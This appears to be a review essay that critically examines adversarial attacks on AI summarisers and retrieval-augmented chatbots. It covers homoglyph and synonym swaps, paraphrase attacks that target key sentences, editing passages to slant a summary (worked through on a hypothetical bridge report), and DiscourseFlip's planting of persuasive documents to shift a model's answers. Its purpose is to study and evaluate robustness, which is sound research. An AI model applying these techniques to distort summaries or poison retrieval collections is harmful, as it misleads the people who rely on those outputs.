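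Ordinary misspellings break words up in the same way. Chen and colleagues changed "conference" to "confecence" in a report on a meeting of European and Mediterranean ministers, and BART's summary placed the meeting in Greece, which the report does not mention. When they added natural typing errors to the Gigaword test set at increasing rates, the scores of BART and SSTIA fell markedly on every measure. Some of the damage from rare synonyms may also come from how the tokeniser splits them. When "attorney" was changed to "barrister", BART's summary ended with the fragment "barris", perhaps because the model failed to complete a word it had to build from several pieces.

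Unlike a misspelling, a good homoglyph leaves the document looking the same to a human reader, so its meaning cannot have changed. If the summary's content changes by more than it does between ordinary runs, the system must be at fault. Few synonym attacks preserve meaning this reliably. However, software that inspects character codes can find homoglyphs that a reader would miss.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, give the example of a six-sentence report on solar power. The first sentence is about a breakthrough at Stanford University, and the second is about a new silicon nanowire design that converts 40% more energy. The original summary opened with both. After the researchers replaced the "n" in "silicon" with a lookalike character, the summary began with the six months of testing and left out both the breakthrough and the 40% figure.

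Tokenisation explains only part of this example. A broken "silicon" could make the second sentence hard to use, but the unaltered first sentence was also missing from the summary. Perhaps the model treats the two sentences as a unit, or perhaps the summary would have varied anyway. The paper does not name the model or report repeated runs. It describes the lookalike as Cyrillic, but the nearest Cyrillic letter has a square top in upright type, so an attentive reader might spot it.

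Thota and Nilizadeh's 2024 experiments on lead bias provide better evidence. Replacing words in the opening sentences with synonyms reduced how often chatbots' summaries included those sentences by nearly 5%, and deleting words reduced it by 12%. Both effects were smaller than in the encoder-decoder models, but homoglyphs remained effective against the chatbots. This fits the account of tokenisation. "Car" and "automobile" appear in so many of the same contexts in a chatbot's training data that swapping them makes little difference, but words with one Cyrillic letter in the middle are far rarer there.

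### Do word substitutions rarely matter?

Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing*, claim that word substitution rarely affects summarisers, because advanced models use information from whole sentences. This claim motivates their attack, which rewords sentences. They cite no experiment to support it, and they test paraphrasing sentences, deleting them, and translating them into German and back, but not replacing individual words.

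Li's 2025 thesis repeats the claim almost word for word and then reports results that contradict it. The thesis compares several attacks, including TextFooler, an earlier method that replaces words with synonyms. Across PEGASUS, T5 and BART and five datasets, TextFooler lowered ROUGE-1 by between 22.2 and 28.5 points. Li's paraphrase attack always lowered it more, by 22.7 to 33.1 points, but the difference was often small, and on PEGASUS with CNN/DailyMail it was about half a point. TextFooler was weakest relative to paraphrasing on BART with one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, where it still caused a drop 77% as large.

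Those losses are suspiciously large compared with Chen and colleagues' 4 to 7 points. Li does not report how many words TextFooler changed, so it may have rewritten much of each document. Li also drew the test documents from the training portion of each collection. A model can score unusually well on documents it has already seen, and may then lose more when the wording changes. The thesis gives BART a score of 62.11 on unaltered CNN/DailyMail articles, whereas Mu and Lim's comparison gave it 44.16. It is also not entirely clear what the numbers mean, because Li defines success as a fall in ROUGE but in one passage interprets the same high values as a sign that the summaries stayed good. The results are too uncertain to establish how much word substitution matters, but they give no reason to think it rarely matters.

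The choice of word explains some of the disagreement. Most words in a long article have no influence on the summary, so replacing one at random will usually do nothing. Li and Liu's claim is probably true of random replacements. SummAttacker does not choose words at random. When Chen and colleagues gave it a longer list of candidate substitutes, every model performed worse, which suggests that the choice of substitute matters too. How much it matters is unclear, because neither they nor Cheng and colleagues compared their attacks with random substitutions of the same number of words.

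Some of the 4-point loss also comes from how ROUGE scores summaries. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the attack changed "spokesman" to "spokesperson" in a report on Fidel Ramos, then president of the Philippines. SSTIA's summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Both summaries are correct, but the human summary contains "philippine president" and not "ramos", so the ROUGE-1 F1 score falls from 0.92 to 0.67. If many of the summaries behind the loss changed in this way, word substitution altered the wording of summaries more often than it made them false. Chen and colleagues' examples also include real errors, and an average ROUGE score cannot distinguish these from harmless changes in wording.

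The age of the model also matters, though there is less evidence for this. The keyword attack succeeded less often on the transformer than on the recurrent network, and synonyms affected the chatbots of 2024 less than they affected BART and its contemporaries. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested nine models, including the newer Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and calculated the relative increase in how often summaries left out the opening sentences. The average for models with no poisoned training data was 3.0. Taken literally, that means the omission rate quadrupled, but Thota and Nilizadeh call these models stable, so the figure may be a percentage. It also averages eleven kinds of change, from misspellings to reordered documents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing words.

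Paschali and colleagues' radiology experiment isolated word substitutions in newer models, but those substitutions were meant to change the diagnosis. A test of Li and Liu's claim on the same models would have to use substitutions that don't change the diagnosis, such as "kidney" for "renal", and count the findings that go missing or change.

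## How do paraphrase attacks work, and what limits them?

Li and Liu's attack finds the sentences that matter most to the summary and replaces them with paraphrases. It is a black-box attack because both steps use only the summariser's output. Li and Liu tested it on PEGASUS in a two-page abstract, and Li's thesis extends the tests to T5 and BART.

### Finding the sentences to reword

To measure how much a sentence matters, the attack deletes it and runs the summariser on the rest of the document. It then compares the ROUGE scores of the new summary and the full document's summary, using a human-written summary as the reference for both. The attack restores the sentence before deleting the next one. A document with n sentences needs n + 1 runs, so the eight-sentence bridge report would need nine.

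Suppose the summary of the full report scores 0.60. Deleting sentence 5, about the footbridge, leaves the score unchanged. Deleting sentence 8 removes the reopening date and lowers the score to 0.40, so sentence 8 is the better target.

The published formula gets this the wrong way round. It defines the importance of sentence i as

Gᵢ = ROUGE without sentence i − ROUGE with all sentences

and Li's thesis states that a higher G means a more important sentence. Sentence 8 then scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and sentence 5 scores 0, so an attacker who picked the highest values would reword the sentence about the footbridge. The pseudocode, which is the same in both publications, subtracts in the opposite order and gives sentence 8 a score of +0.20. But it omits a step: it takes the first few entries of the list without sorting them, which would select the opening sentences of every document. Neither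 mistake seems to have been in the program that produced the results. The amount of damage depended on the ranking method, which could not happen without sorting. This ranking also did more damage than two simpler ones, which would be odd if it had picked the least important sentences.

The attack rewords 20% of the sentences, up to five. A paraphrasing model rewrites each chosen sentence with different vocabulary and grammar. The attack generates only one paraphrase per sentence, so only the choice of sentences is targeted.

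That choice requires a human summary of the document under attack, which a real attacker will rarely have. The attacker might be able to use the model's own earlier summary instead, but neither paper tests this.

### The reported damage

Li compared paraphrasing with four earlier attacks. AdSent adds a distracting sentence, UAT adds a fixed string of trigger words, HotFlip uses gradients to choose which characters or words to swap, and TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. The table gives the fall in ROUGE-1, in points out of 100, for two of the five collections. XSum is the collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

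| Summariser and collection | AdSent | UAT | HotFlip | TextFooler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 23.95 | 19.12 | 19.08 | 27.89 | 31.61 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 20.45 | 21.15 | 20.58 | 22.15 | 22.71 |
| T5, XSum | 24.07 | 30.97 | 24.15 | 28.51 | 32.01 |
| T5, CNN/DailyMail | 22.13 | 24.59 | 23.17 | 25.12 | 27.43 |
| BART, XSum | 20.47 | 24.03 | 21.34 | 25.48 | 33.14 |
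| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 21.19 | 23.14 | 22.08 | 24.58 | 30.87 |

Paraphrasing also did the most damage in the other three collections (how-to articles, Reddit posts and sets of related news stories). Averaged over all five collections, its margin over TextFooler was 1.7 points on PEGASUS, 2.6 on T5 and 6.0 on BART. Li does not explain why BART is so much more sensitive to paraphrase, and gives no margins of error.

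A ranking of attacks also means little unless they were all tested under the same limits. Among attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack. But when Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits on meaning and grammar, GeneticAttack's search method did better. TextFooler had done well because its limits were looser. Li doesn't report how much text each of the five attacks changed, so paraphrasing could have done well for the same reason.

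The thesis gives two different results for PEGASUS on XSum under nominally the same settings. Paraphrasing lowers ROUGE-1 by 31.61 points in the comparison above, but by only 18.4 in a later comparison of ranking methods. According to the thesis, the first experiment used documents from the training portion of the collection and the second used the test portion. This does not seem to explain the gap, because Li and Liu's abstract had already reported the 18.4 figure for documents from the training portion. The two experiments may have used different versions of ROUGE, since the abstract reports F1 and the thesis prints a formula for recall. If 18.4 is the comparable figure, paraphrasing was the weakest of the five attacks on this model and collection, because the other four all lowered the score by more.

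### A second experiment with smaller effects

*Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (2024) is the nearest thing to an independent check. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues wanted to measure robustness to ordinary rewording, not to build an attack. For each sentence of the human summary, they found the article sentence with the most similar vocabulary and had Llama 2 paraphrase it. They then summarised the original and reworded articles with four general language models and with fine-tuned versions of BART and PEGASUS.

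Since the two experiments start from different ROUGE scores, the table expresses each fall as a percentage of the score before the attack.

| Summariser and collection | Askari and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 3% | 66% (or 39%, from the lower figure) |
| BART, XSum | 3% | 65% |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 14% | 35% |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 13% | 50% |

The losses in Li's experiment are between two and a half and more than twenty times as large as those in the other experiment. XSum was also the more vulnerable collection in Li's experiment but the less vulnerable one in the other.

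Li reworded about four sentences per XSum article, compared with one for Askari and colleagues. This probably explains only a little of the gap, since Askari and colleagues also tried rewording three, and Llama 2's loss grew only from 2.5% to 3.1%. Choosing sentences by the effect of deleting them may be much more damaging than choosing them by vocabulary. Li's paraphrases may also have been less accurate, and the use of training documents may have inflated the losses. Separating these explanations would require rerunning one experiment under the other's conditions.

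Askari and colleagues included two of the controls that Li's experiment lacks. First, they reworded the same number of randomly chosen, less relevant sentences. Llama 2's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail fell by 1.6%, compared with 7.1% when they reworded the relevant ones. On Reddit posts, the falls were 0.7% and 3.9%. The choice of sentence therefore matters a great deal. Second, they summarised unaltered articles twice, and the average scores mostly changed by less than 1%. Random variation in the models' output therefore doesn't explain the losses on its own, although an average over thousands of articles can hide large differences between two summaries of the same article.

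By contrast, GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score on XSum rose by 16.2% after the paraphrasing. The researchers had generated the two sets of summaries three months apart, and OpenAI regularly updated the model, so the rise may have nothing to do with the paraphrasing. In a smaller run with output randomness set to zero, the score fell by 3.4%.

Student raters also judged some of the summaries of XSum articles and Reddit posts. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and collection, they called 78% of the summaries faithful both before and after the paraphrasing. Their average rating for relevance, meaning whether the summary had picked the important content, fell from 3.3 to 3.1 out of 5. In the instructions, "faithful" meant little more than "on topic", so the raters could have missed wrong details. Still, the ratings fit the study's finding that the models drew on different sentences once the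 key ones were reworded. Paraphrasing would then be better at making a summary omit a fact than at introducing a false one.

### What does rewording add to deletion?

Li and Liu compared paraphrasing with two other ways of treating the chosen sentences: deleting them, and translating them into German and back. They also chose the sentences in three ways. One method, tf-idf, favours words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. TextRank favours sentences that have much in common with the document's other sentences. The third is their own ranking by the effect of deletion on PEGASUS. These are the falls in ROUGE-1 on 1,000 XSum articles:

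| Choice of sentences | Translated and back | Deleted | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf-idf | 10.3 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| TextRank | 11.3 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| Effect of deletion | 14.3 | 17.8 | 18.4 |

Paraphrasing did slightly more damage than deletion in two rows and slightly less in the third, and the two columns have almost identical averages. Choosing sentences by the effect of deleting them made a much bigger difference, roughly five or six points, so most of the attack's advantage comes from choosing the right sentences.

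It is strange that paraphrasing does as much harm as deletion, since a good paraphrase removes no information from the document. There are at least three possible explanations. The paraphrases may have lost the information. The summariser may have overlooked it in its new wording, which would be a fault in the model. Or the summariser may have used the information correctly but repeated the paraphraser's words, which no longer matched the human summary.

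In the last case, the summary would still be correct, and its ROUGE score would fall without any loss that a reader would notice. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to list the facts in the chosen sentences and check which ones also appear in the paraphrase and in the summary.

Li and Liu rejected deletion as an attack because a document without its main sentences would mislead human readers too. This is a good reason, since a summary that omits a deleted fact is still a correct summary of the altered document. Only if a paraphrase keeps the fact should the summariser still find it. In that case, paraphrasing gives better evidence of a fault than deletion, even when it does no more damage.

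### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Li's thesis prints two altered news items in full, and in one of them the paraphrase omits a fact. The original reports that Lake Enigma was discovered under two miles of Antarctic ice, and that scientists think it has been cut off from the surface for over 15 million years. The paraphrase keeps the lake's size, its depth and the possibility of ancient microbes, but leaves out the isolation and the 15 million years, so a summary of it could not correctly mention either.

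Li checks for this kind of drift with a similarity score, which compares sentences using word vectors from BERT, a language model. In the abstract's experiment, the paraphrases scored 72.8 on average, while the back-translated sentences scored 75.8 and did less damage. Neither publication reports any human evaluation of the paraphrases, so it is unclear how much of the original meaning is preserved at a score of 72.8.

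Such scores can even be higher for the worse paraphrase. Askari and colleagues tried three paraphrasing models on ten sentences each. A paraphraser based on PEGASUS had the highest BERTScore, 94.3, and Llama 2 had the lowest, 92.2, but the researchers chose Llama 2 because its paraphrases were clearly better. In one test sentence, a man named Zarif left his country in 1977 and then took degrees at American universities. The PEGASUS paraphrase left out his departure and added that he earned the degrees "while he was still in the country". It copied more of the original wording than Llama 2's paraphrase did, which raised its similarity score.

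Llama 2's paraphrases also contained mistakes. A Reddit user wrote that something had happened five years ago and that he was 18 now, but the paraphrase said he was 18 when it happened. On a metric that partly checks whether a summary follows logically from the human one, scores for Llama 2's summaries fell by about 1% or less in the two main news collections but by 23.5% on Reddit. The Reddit paraphrases were also the least similar to the originals. Paraphrasing errors may explain the larger drop, since some of the summaries may have accurately reflected a paraphrase that was already wrong.

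Morris and colleagues note that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, and their survey lists paraphrase attacks among those that are supposed to do so. A program that produces paraphrases can still fail to preserve meaning. They tested only synonym attacks, and some of the results were absurd. For example, TextFooler had changed a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

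They also criticised how earlier studies had asked people about meaning. The paper that introduced TextFooler, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), had judges decide whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning instead. Judges would probably call the Lake Enigma paraphrase similar to the original, but whether they said it preserved the meaning would depend on how closely they read it.

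Better language models reduce the problem, but their attacks succeed less often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, used a language model to suggest synonyms for an attack on sentiment classifiers, leaving names and pronouns unchanged. Human judgements matched the correct label for 89.1% of the altered texts, compared with 90.2% for the originals and 78.3% for TextFooler. But on film reviews the attack fooled the classifier only 53.7% of the time, while TextFooler succeeded 76.0% of the time under the same constraints and 98.7% without them. As in Morris and colleagues' experiment, controlling meaning more closely made attacks less successful. These results concern word changes and classifiers, but there is no obvious reason why sentence paraphrases and summarisers would be different.

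The most relevant recent figures on paraphrasing longer texts come from privacy research. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Claude paraphrased 250 collections of tweets to disguise their authors' style. GPT-4.1 judged that 97.6% of the paraphrases kept the meaning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash put the figure at 92.0%. The judges considered the overall context of each collection and did not compare it fact by fact, so a paraphrase that lost one number could easily have passed. People who look at single sentences still find errors. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), for example, a GPT model changed a family "with young kids" into one "alongside young kids".

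### Rewording one sentence at a time

Li's attack rewrites each sentence without regard to the others, though sentences in a document depend on one another. Sentence 2 of the bridge report says that inspectors found cracks in two of "its" steel beams. Nothing in that sentence shows that "its" refers to a bridge, so a paraphraser given only that sentence might write "the building's steel beams". The new sentence is fluent and a reasonable paraphrase in isolation, but it doesn't fit the document.

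Lin, Cai and Wan (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Paraphrase Generation with Sentence Rewriting and Reordering*, give an example of sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing going badly wrong. In a commentary on American foreign policy, their baseline model changed a move "away from the middle east" to one "from the middle of the east". In the last sentence, it changed the lack of peace with Israel to a lack of peace "with the island of the region". The model may simply have been poor, but a reader of the whole passage, which names the Middle East repeatedly, would not have made the first mistake.

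Lin and colleagues built a system called CoRPG to paraphrase a document as a whole, which can change the order of the sentences as well as their wording. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into vectors without recording its position in the document.
2. A language model estimates, for every pair of sentences, how likely it is that one should come before the other. Wherever the probability is at least 0.5, the system draws a link between the two. A second network passes information along these links, so that each sentence's vector also reflects what could come before or after it.
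3. A decoder writes a new document from the combined vectors.

No collection of documents paired with their paraphrases existed for training, so Lin and colleagues made a substitute. They cut news commentaries into five-sentence passages, had an ordinary paraphraser reword every sentence, and trained CoRPG to recover the original passage from the reworded sentences without access to their order. Many sets of sentences make sense in more than one order, so on new documents CoRPG often orders the sentences differently than the author did.

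Six graduate students rated 100 outputs of each system from 1 to 5:

| Method | Same meaning | Variety | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 3.72 | 3.53 | 3.75 |
| The same, then shuffled | 3.16 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| CoRPG | 3.96 | 4.12 | 3.86 |

Shuffling the sentences at random made the text less coherent, and the raters also thought it kept less of the meaning, although the sentences were unchanged. CoRPG changed the order and scored slightly better than sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing on both coherence and meaning. It still made factual errors. In the printed example, the Middle East remains central to the world's energy supply "for a decade or so", where the original has "decades to come". Lin and colleagues did not test their paraphrases on a summariser, and their documents were only five sentences long. CoRPG also cannot reliably merge or split sentences, as human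 writers often do.

An attacker today would hardly need a special system. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how to identify which language model wrote a text, gave a paraphrasing model the full passage and instructed it to rewrite only certain sentences, keeping every fact, number and reference. A model given the whole bridge report in this way could see what "its" refers to, so the limit on Li's paraphraser need not apply to later ones.

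Research on simplification suggests that rewriting an entire document remains harder, although some loss of detail is part of the aim in simplification. Perstin and Färber (2026), in *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification*, report that language models given only instructions often simplify documents inconsistently. *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reorganises the paragraphs and adds subheadings before simplifying the sentences and words. People rated its output 4.32 out of 5 for coherence and 3.54 for faithfulness. When the reorganising stage was removed, coherence was 3.66 and faithfulness 3.75. If whole-document paraphrase involves the same trade-off, an attacker who makes the new text read smoothly may move it further from the original's meaning.

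The automatic measures in this area would not show whether that had happened. *RLDE* (2026), a paper on editing student essays, measures coherence by the similarity of neighbouring sentences and faithfulness by the similarity of vectors for the two whole documents. Changing only one of the two repair costs in the bridge report makes the report contradict itself, but would barely change either score.

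### Errors that the attacker does not choose

Li's method is of little use to an attacker who wants a particular distortion, because it ranks sentences by how far the ROUGE score falls, regardless of what the new summary claims. The haulage firm in the bridge example wants a summary that does not mention heavy lorries, but the attack might produce one that omits the detour instead, or one that mentions the lorries in different words. After the attack on the Lake Enigma item, PEGASUS generated a claim that scientists had warned of contamination and unknown dangers, which an attacker probably would not have planned.

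Attacks on other kinds of system show that an attacker can choose paraphrases to push a system towards a particular output. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes one such attack on text classifiers. It starts with a set of possible paraphrases for every sentence and tries each of them in the document. It keeps the one that most raises the classifier's score for the attacker's chosen label, and repeats the process until the score is high enough or it has changed the maximum number of sentences.

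*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applies a similar idea to automated fact-checking, where a program retrieves evidence for or against a claim. Its "omitting paraphrase" attack generates several paraphrases of the most relevant evidence and keeps the one that a retrieval model ranks lowest for that claim. The evidence stays online for people to read, but the program is less likely to find it.

In principle, an attacker could filter paraphrases in the same way by their effect on a summary, and keep one whose summary leaves out the lorries. The attacker would have to run the summariser on every candidate, and trying many candidates makes it more likely that one succeeds by chance. This might work well for omissions, since the models in Askari and colleagues' experiment drew on other sentences after a paraphrase. Inserting a chosen falsehood would be much harder, because the attacker would have to wait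 for the model to produce it by chance.

### The dilemma, and the best reply

These limits reflect a dilemma for the attacker. A paraphrase that preserves the source's meaning can succeed as an attack only if the summariser is sensitive to wording. If the paraphrase changes the meaning, the new summary may be a correct account of the changed source, in which case the attacker could have achieved the same result more reliably by editing the fact directly.

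Li suggests that paraphrases might avoid this problem by keeping every fact and shifting only the emphasis, so that fact-checkers have nothing to object to. The bridge report could say "Heavy lorries are to blame, according to the council" in place of "The council blames heavy lorries". Both versions attribute the claim, but the new one puts the accusation first. A summary that then gave the lorries more prominence would be correctly following its source. Emphasis is part of what a document communicates, so this kind of paraphrase is also inexact, though this is harder to prove. The experiments in the thesis do not measure emphasis.

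A better reply is that sensitivity to wording is a fault. Michel and colleagues argue that a good model should give equivalent outputs for two inputs with the same meaning, so a drastic change in the output exposes a weakness. On this view, the first half of the dilemma is not an objection, because the attack is meant to find such weaknesses.

Li's other printed example supports this reply. The news item reports that archaeologists in the Scottish Highlands have found a Viking burial site with weapons, jewellery and a longship. The attack reworded one of its five sentences, changing no facts except that the "preserved" longship became "well-preserved". PEGASUS had summarised the original as a discovery that offered insights into Norse history. Its summary of the reworded item said that some researchers were warning that the site "could be cursed". Neither version mentions a curse or a warning,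 so the claim cannot have come from the source.

The Lake Enigma summary is a fault for the same reason. The paraphrase was inexact, but a change to the source excuses only the changes in the summary that follow from it. The summary mentions contamination and danger, which appear in neither version of the item. Leaving out the lake's 15 million years of isolation does not explain these additions, since long isolation would, if anything, be a reason to worry about contaminating the lake.

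Two examples do not show how often this happens. Li presumably chose them because they were striking, and gives no count of invented claims before and after the attack. PEGASUS may also invent things about unaltered documents. Li concludes that the attack actively leads the model to fabricate emotional content, but establishing that would require knowing how often a harmless rewording of another sentence has the same result.

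Studies of classifiers provide firmer evidence that some attacks work without changing the meaning. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, some of its attacks still succeeded. In one, a review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made the classifier label it positive. A comparable study of summarisers would discard every paraphrase that loses or alters a fact, then count the false statements in summaries of the rest.

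If such a study found many false statements, they would matter even without an attacker. Two honest reporters will describe the same burial site in different words, and a summariser this sensitive to wording could falsely mention a curse in its summary of one of their articles.

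## How can whole passages be changed while the document stays coherent?

An attacker who paraphrases leaves every sentence in place and tries to keep the facts the same. An attacker who changes whole passages can move, add or remove them, or rewrite them to make a different point. But the rest of the document may refer to the old passage or rely on it, so one change often requires several more.

### Moving, adding, removing and rewriting

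Moving a passage normally changes no facts, and the attacker relies on lead bias. In the bridge report, the haulage firm could move sentence 3, about the heavy lorries, to the end. The firm would then have to add "for the cracks", because readers might have lost track of what the council blames the lorries for. Someone who wanted to draw attention to the lorries could move the sentence up instead. Neither move would put a false claim into a faithful summary, so this method suits attackers who want to hide or promote something the document already contains.

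People can also manipulate a source while it is still being written. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect employees to adapt what they say in meetings to the software that will summarise the discussion. An employee might choose the best moment to speak, repeat a point, or use stock phrases that the software tends to pick up. Evron and Schneier call this AI summarization optimization, after search-engine optimisation. Their essay is a prediction and contains no experiment.

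An attacker can add a passage to get a new claim into the summary. The passage can also push an existing claim out, because a summary has limited room. If the firm adds a paragraph about two inspections that the council postponed, a one-sentence summary might mention the inspections and leave out the lorries. The paragraph could be true, in which case a fact-checker would find nothing in it to correct. Adding is also the only option for someone who cannot edit the existing text, such as the author of one new document in a large set.

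Removing a passage is the surest way to keep a fact out of a summary, since a faithful summariser includes only what is in its source. Nothing else in the bridge report mentions the lorries, so the firm could delete sentence 3 without leaving a gap. Deleting sentence 2 would be harder, because the council would then be blaming lorries for damage that the report has not described. The attack fails if the summariser is also given another document that still contains the fact.

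Rewriting can change a passage's emphasis or its claim. To change the emphasis, the firm could merge sentences 2 and 3 into "Inspectors had found cracks, which the council attributes to heavy lorries, in two of its steel beams". The accusation remains, but in a subordinate clause that a short summary could easily drop. To change the claim, the firm could write that the inspectors blame the council for letting the beams rust. Changing the claim is the most direct way to slant a summary, but it risks contradicting other parts of the document.

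### How one change leads to others

A fact can come up again later in a document because another sentence repeats it, refers to it with a pronoun, or uses it as a reason. Suppose an attacker changes the cause of the bridge's closure from cracked beams to a flood that has washed away the ground under one of its piers. The attacker then has to check every sentence:

- Sentence 1 gives only the closure and its date, so it can stay.
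- Sentence 2 gives the old cause, so the attacker must replace it.
- Sentence 3 blames lorries for the cracks. Lorries do not cause floods, so the sentence has to blame something else, such as heavy rain.
- Sentence 4, about the detour, depends on the closure but not on its cause.
- Sentence 5 sends pedestrians over a footbridge that presumably crosses the same river. Readers may wonder why the flood spared it, so a careful attacker would add an explanation.
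- Sentences 6 and 7 can stay, because there is still damage to repair and the county can still pay half.
- Sentence 8 can stay if March is a believable date for the new repairs.

The attacker needs two edits to avoid an obvious conflict and a third to avoid an awkward question. Other causes need fewer edits or more:

| New explanation for the closure | Sentences that must change | Sentences that become odd |
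|---|---|---|
| The beams cracked because the council let them rust | 3 | none |
| A flood has undermined a pier | 2, 3 | 5 |
| The council and the county are in court over who owns the bridge | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 8 |

Nothing is broken in the ownership dispute, so there is no reason for the report to mention repairs or who will pay for them. The date in sentence 8 is odd because the council can hardly know when a court will decide.

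The number of edits a change needs has little to do with how much it matters to the attacker. The haulage firm wants the council blamed instead of the lorries, and this takes only one edit because no other sentence relies on who is at fault. An attacker should therefore look for claims that the rest of the document does not rely on. These may be harder to find in a long document. An inquiry report, for example, is likely to repeat its main finding in the opening summary, the chapter on causes and the recommendations.

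Every extra edit also counts towards the attacker's limit on perturbation size. The ownership dispute requires rewriting half of the report's sentences. An attacker with a tight limit may have to leave some contradictions in place or choose a lie that needs fewer edits.

### How well can software measure coherence?

One automatic measure of coherence, which *RLDE* applies to student essays, is the similarity of neighbouring sentences. It can detect a paragraph on an unrelated subject, but "The council blames heavy lorries" would probably still score well after a sentence about a flooded bridge, because both concern a damaged bridge.

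Another approach is to ask a language model whether the document contradicts itself. *ContraDoc* (Jierui Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) tests such checks on documents with planted contradictions. A language model picked out statements in each document and wrote conflicting ones. The researchers then either added a conflicting statement or replaced the original with it, and people checked the result.

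Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, used 449 documents from this collection with one planted contradiction and 442 with none, averaging about 37 sentences each. When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents, but also 39.9% of the consistent ones. When the researchers told it to review its answer, the rates fell to 67.0% and 14.4%. Even when GPT-4o correctly flagged a document in response to the direct question, the sentences it quoted as evidence included the planted one only 70.3% of the time.

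GPT-4o is more than two years old, and newer models may do better. Because false alarms are possible, and because an attack is responsible only for the contradictions it adds, experimenters have to run the check on both the original and the altered document. If it flags both, the flag on the altered version is not evidence that the attack caused a contradiction.

The planted contradictions include mismatched numbers, statements that deny each other, and effects that do not fit their causes. According to *ContraDoc*, GPT-4 could outperform people at finding contradictions but was unreliable on those that required more nuance and context. Changing the cause of the bridge closure can produce this kind of contradiction. If the attacker forgets to edit sentence 3 in the flood version, no sentence denies another, so a checker has to know that lorries do not cause floods. For systems that read several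 documents, *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) covers three types of conflict and acknowledges that real systems may also meet numerical, temporal and causal ones.

Contradiction checks also miss other faults. If the attacker deletes sentence 2, readers can no longer tell what the council blames on the lorries, but no two sentences conflict. If the attacker rewrites the whole document consistently, it is coherent, so a perfect checker would pass it even if its claims were false.

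Automatic checks on meaning can also miss removed text. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite spam and other harmful messages so that a classifier would let them through. Each rewrite also had to pass a language model's check that it was similar to the original. On two collections of spam, the simpler of their two methods fooled Llama 3 in 74% and 75% of cases, compared with 64% and 61% for the more elaborate one. When the researchers read the rewrites, they found many from the simpler method were much shorter and contained only fragments of the original, yet Llama's similarity check had given them high scores. A document with an inconvenient paragraph deleted could pass the same kind of check.

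### Adding documents to a question-answering system

The most thorough recent experiment with added text is *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tests an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for documents relevant to a user's question and a language model answers using them. The attacker wants to shift the opinion expressed in the system's answers on a broad topic. The attacker cannot see inside the search program or the language model, or change the system's instructions, but can plant a few documents in the collection, for example by editing a public website.

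The researchers limited the attack to ten documents per topic, each with up to 500 tokens of persuasive text and up to 100 tokens of edits to help the search program find it. They chose 40 topics from politics, sport, entertainment and society, with an average of 146 related questions each. They call the attack "discourse-level" because its influence spreads across this network of questions. The term is confusing in the same way as "document-level", since it does not refer to the structure of a single document.

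DiscourseFlip first links the questions based on how much their search results overlap and on causal and logical connections that a language model identifies. It groups closely linked questions and drafts a document that supports the attacker's position for one group. A substitute model then answers the questions from the draft alone, and another model checks whether the answers support that position. The attack rewrites the draft until it works for the most important questions, then tries to extend it to a neighbouring group. If the extended draft works noticeably less well on the important questions, the attack returns to the previous version.

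The table gives the share of Llama 3.1's answers that moved towards the attacker's position. The baseline is the best of three earlier attacks, which Gong and colleagues adapted to the same budget.

| Search program | Goal | DiscourseFlip | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | support the topic | 27.1% | 11.0% |
| BGE | oppose it | 32.5% | 14.6% |
| DPR | support the topic | 14.0% | 6.6% |
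| DPR | oppose it | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-Embedding | support the topic | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-Embedding | oppose it | 13.7% | 6.6% |

The attack cannot have caused all of these movements. With Qwen-Embedding, an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG got a planted document into the search results for only 0.8% of the questions when its goal was support, yet 4.5% of the answers moved towards its side. So at least 3.7% of the answers moved even though the language model had not read a planted document. The model or the program that scored the opinions must have varied between runs. If the same variation affected DiscourseFlip, about a third of its 12.1% in that setting could be noise. This variation is too small to explain the results with BGE.

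Another test by Gong and colleagues, on the political topics, bears on whether coherence helps the attacker. When they removed the causal and logical links from their method, planted documents reached the model about as often (in 34.3% of questions, compared with 33.4% before), but the average shift in opinion fell from 30.0% to 24.2%. When they changed the grouping so that it no longer followed these links, planted documents reached the model more often, in 41.0% of questions, but the average shift was only 24.9%. They conclude that a document with a connected argument is more persuasive than one that covers unrelated points. That seems plausible, but they did not measure the documents' coherence, and each variant also changed which arguments the documents contained.

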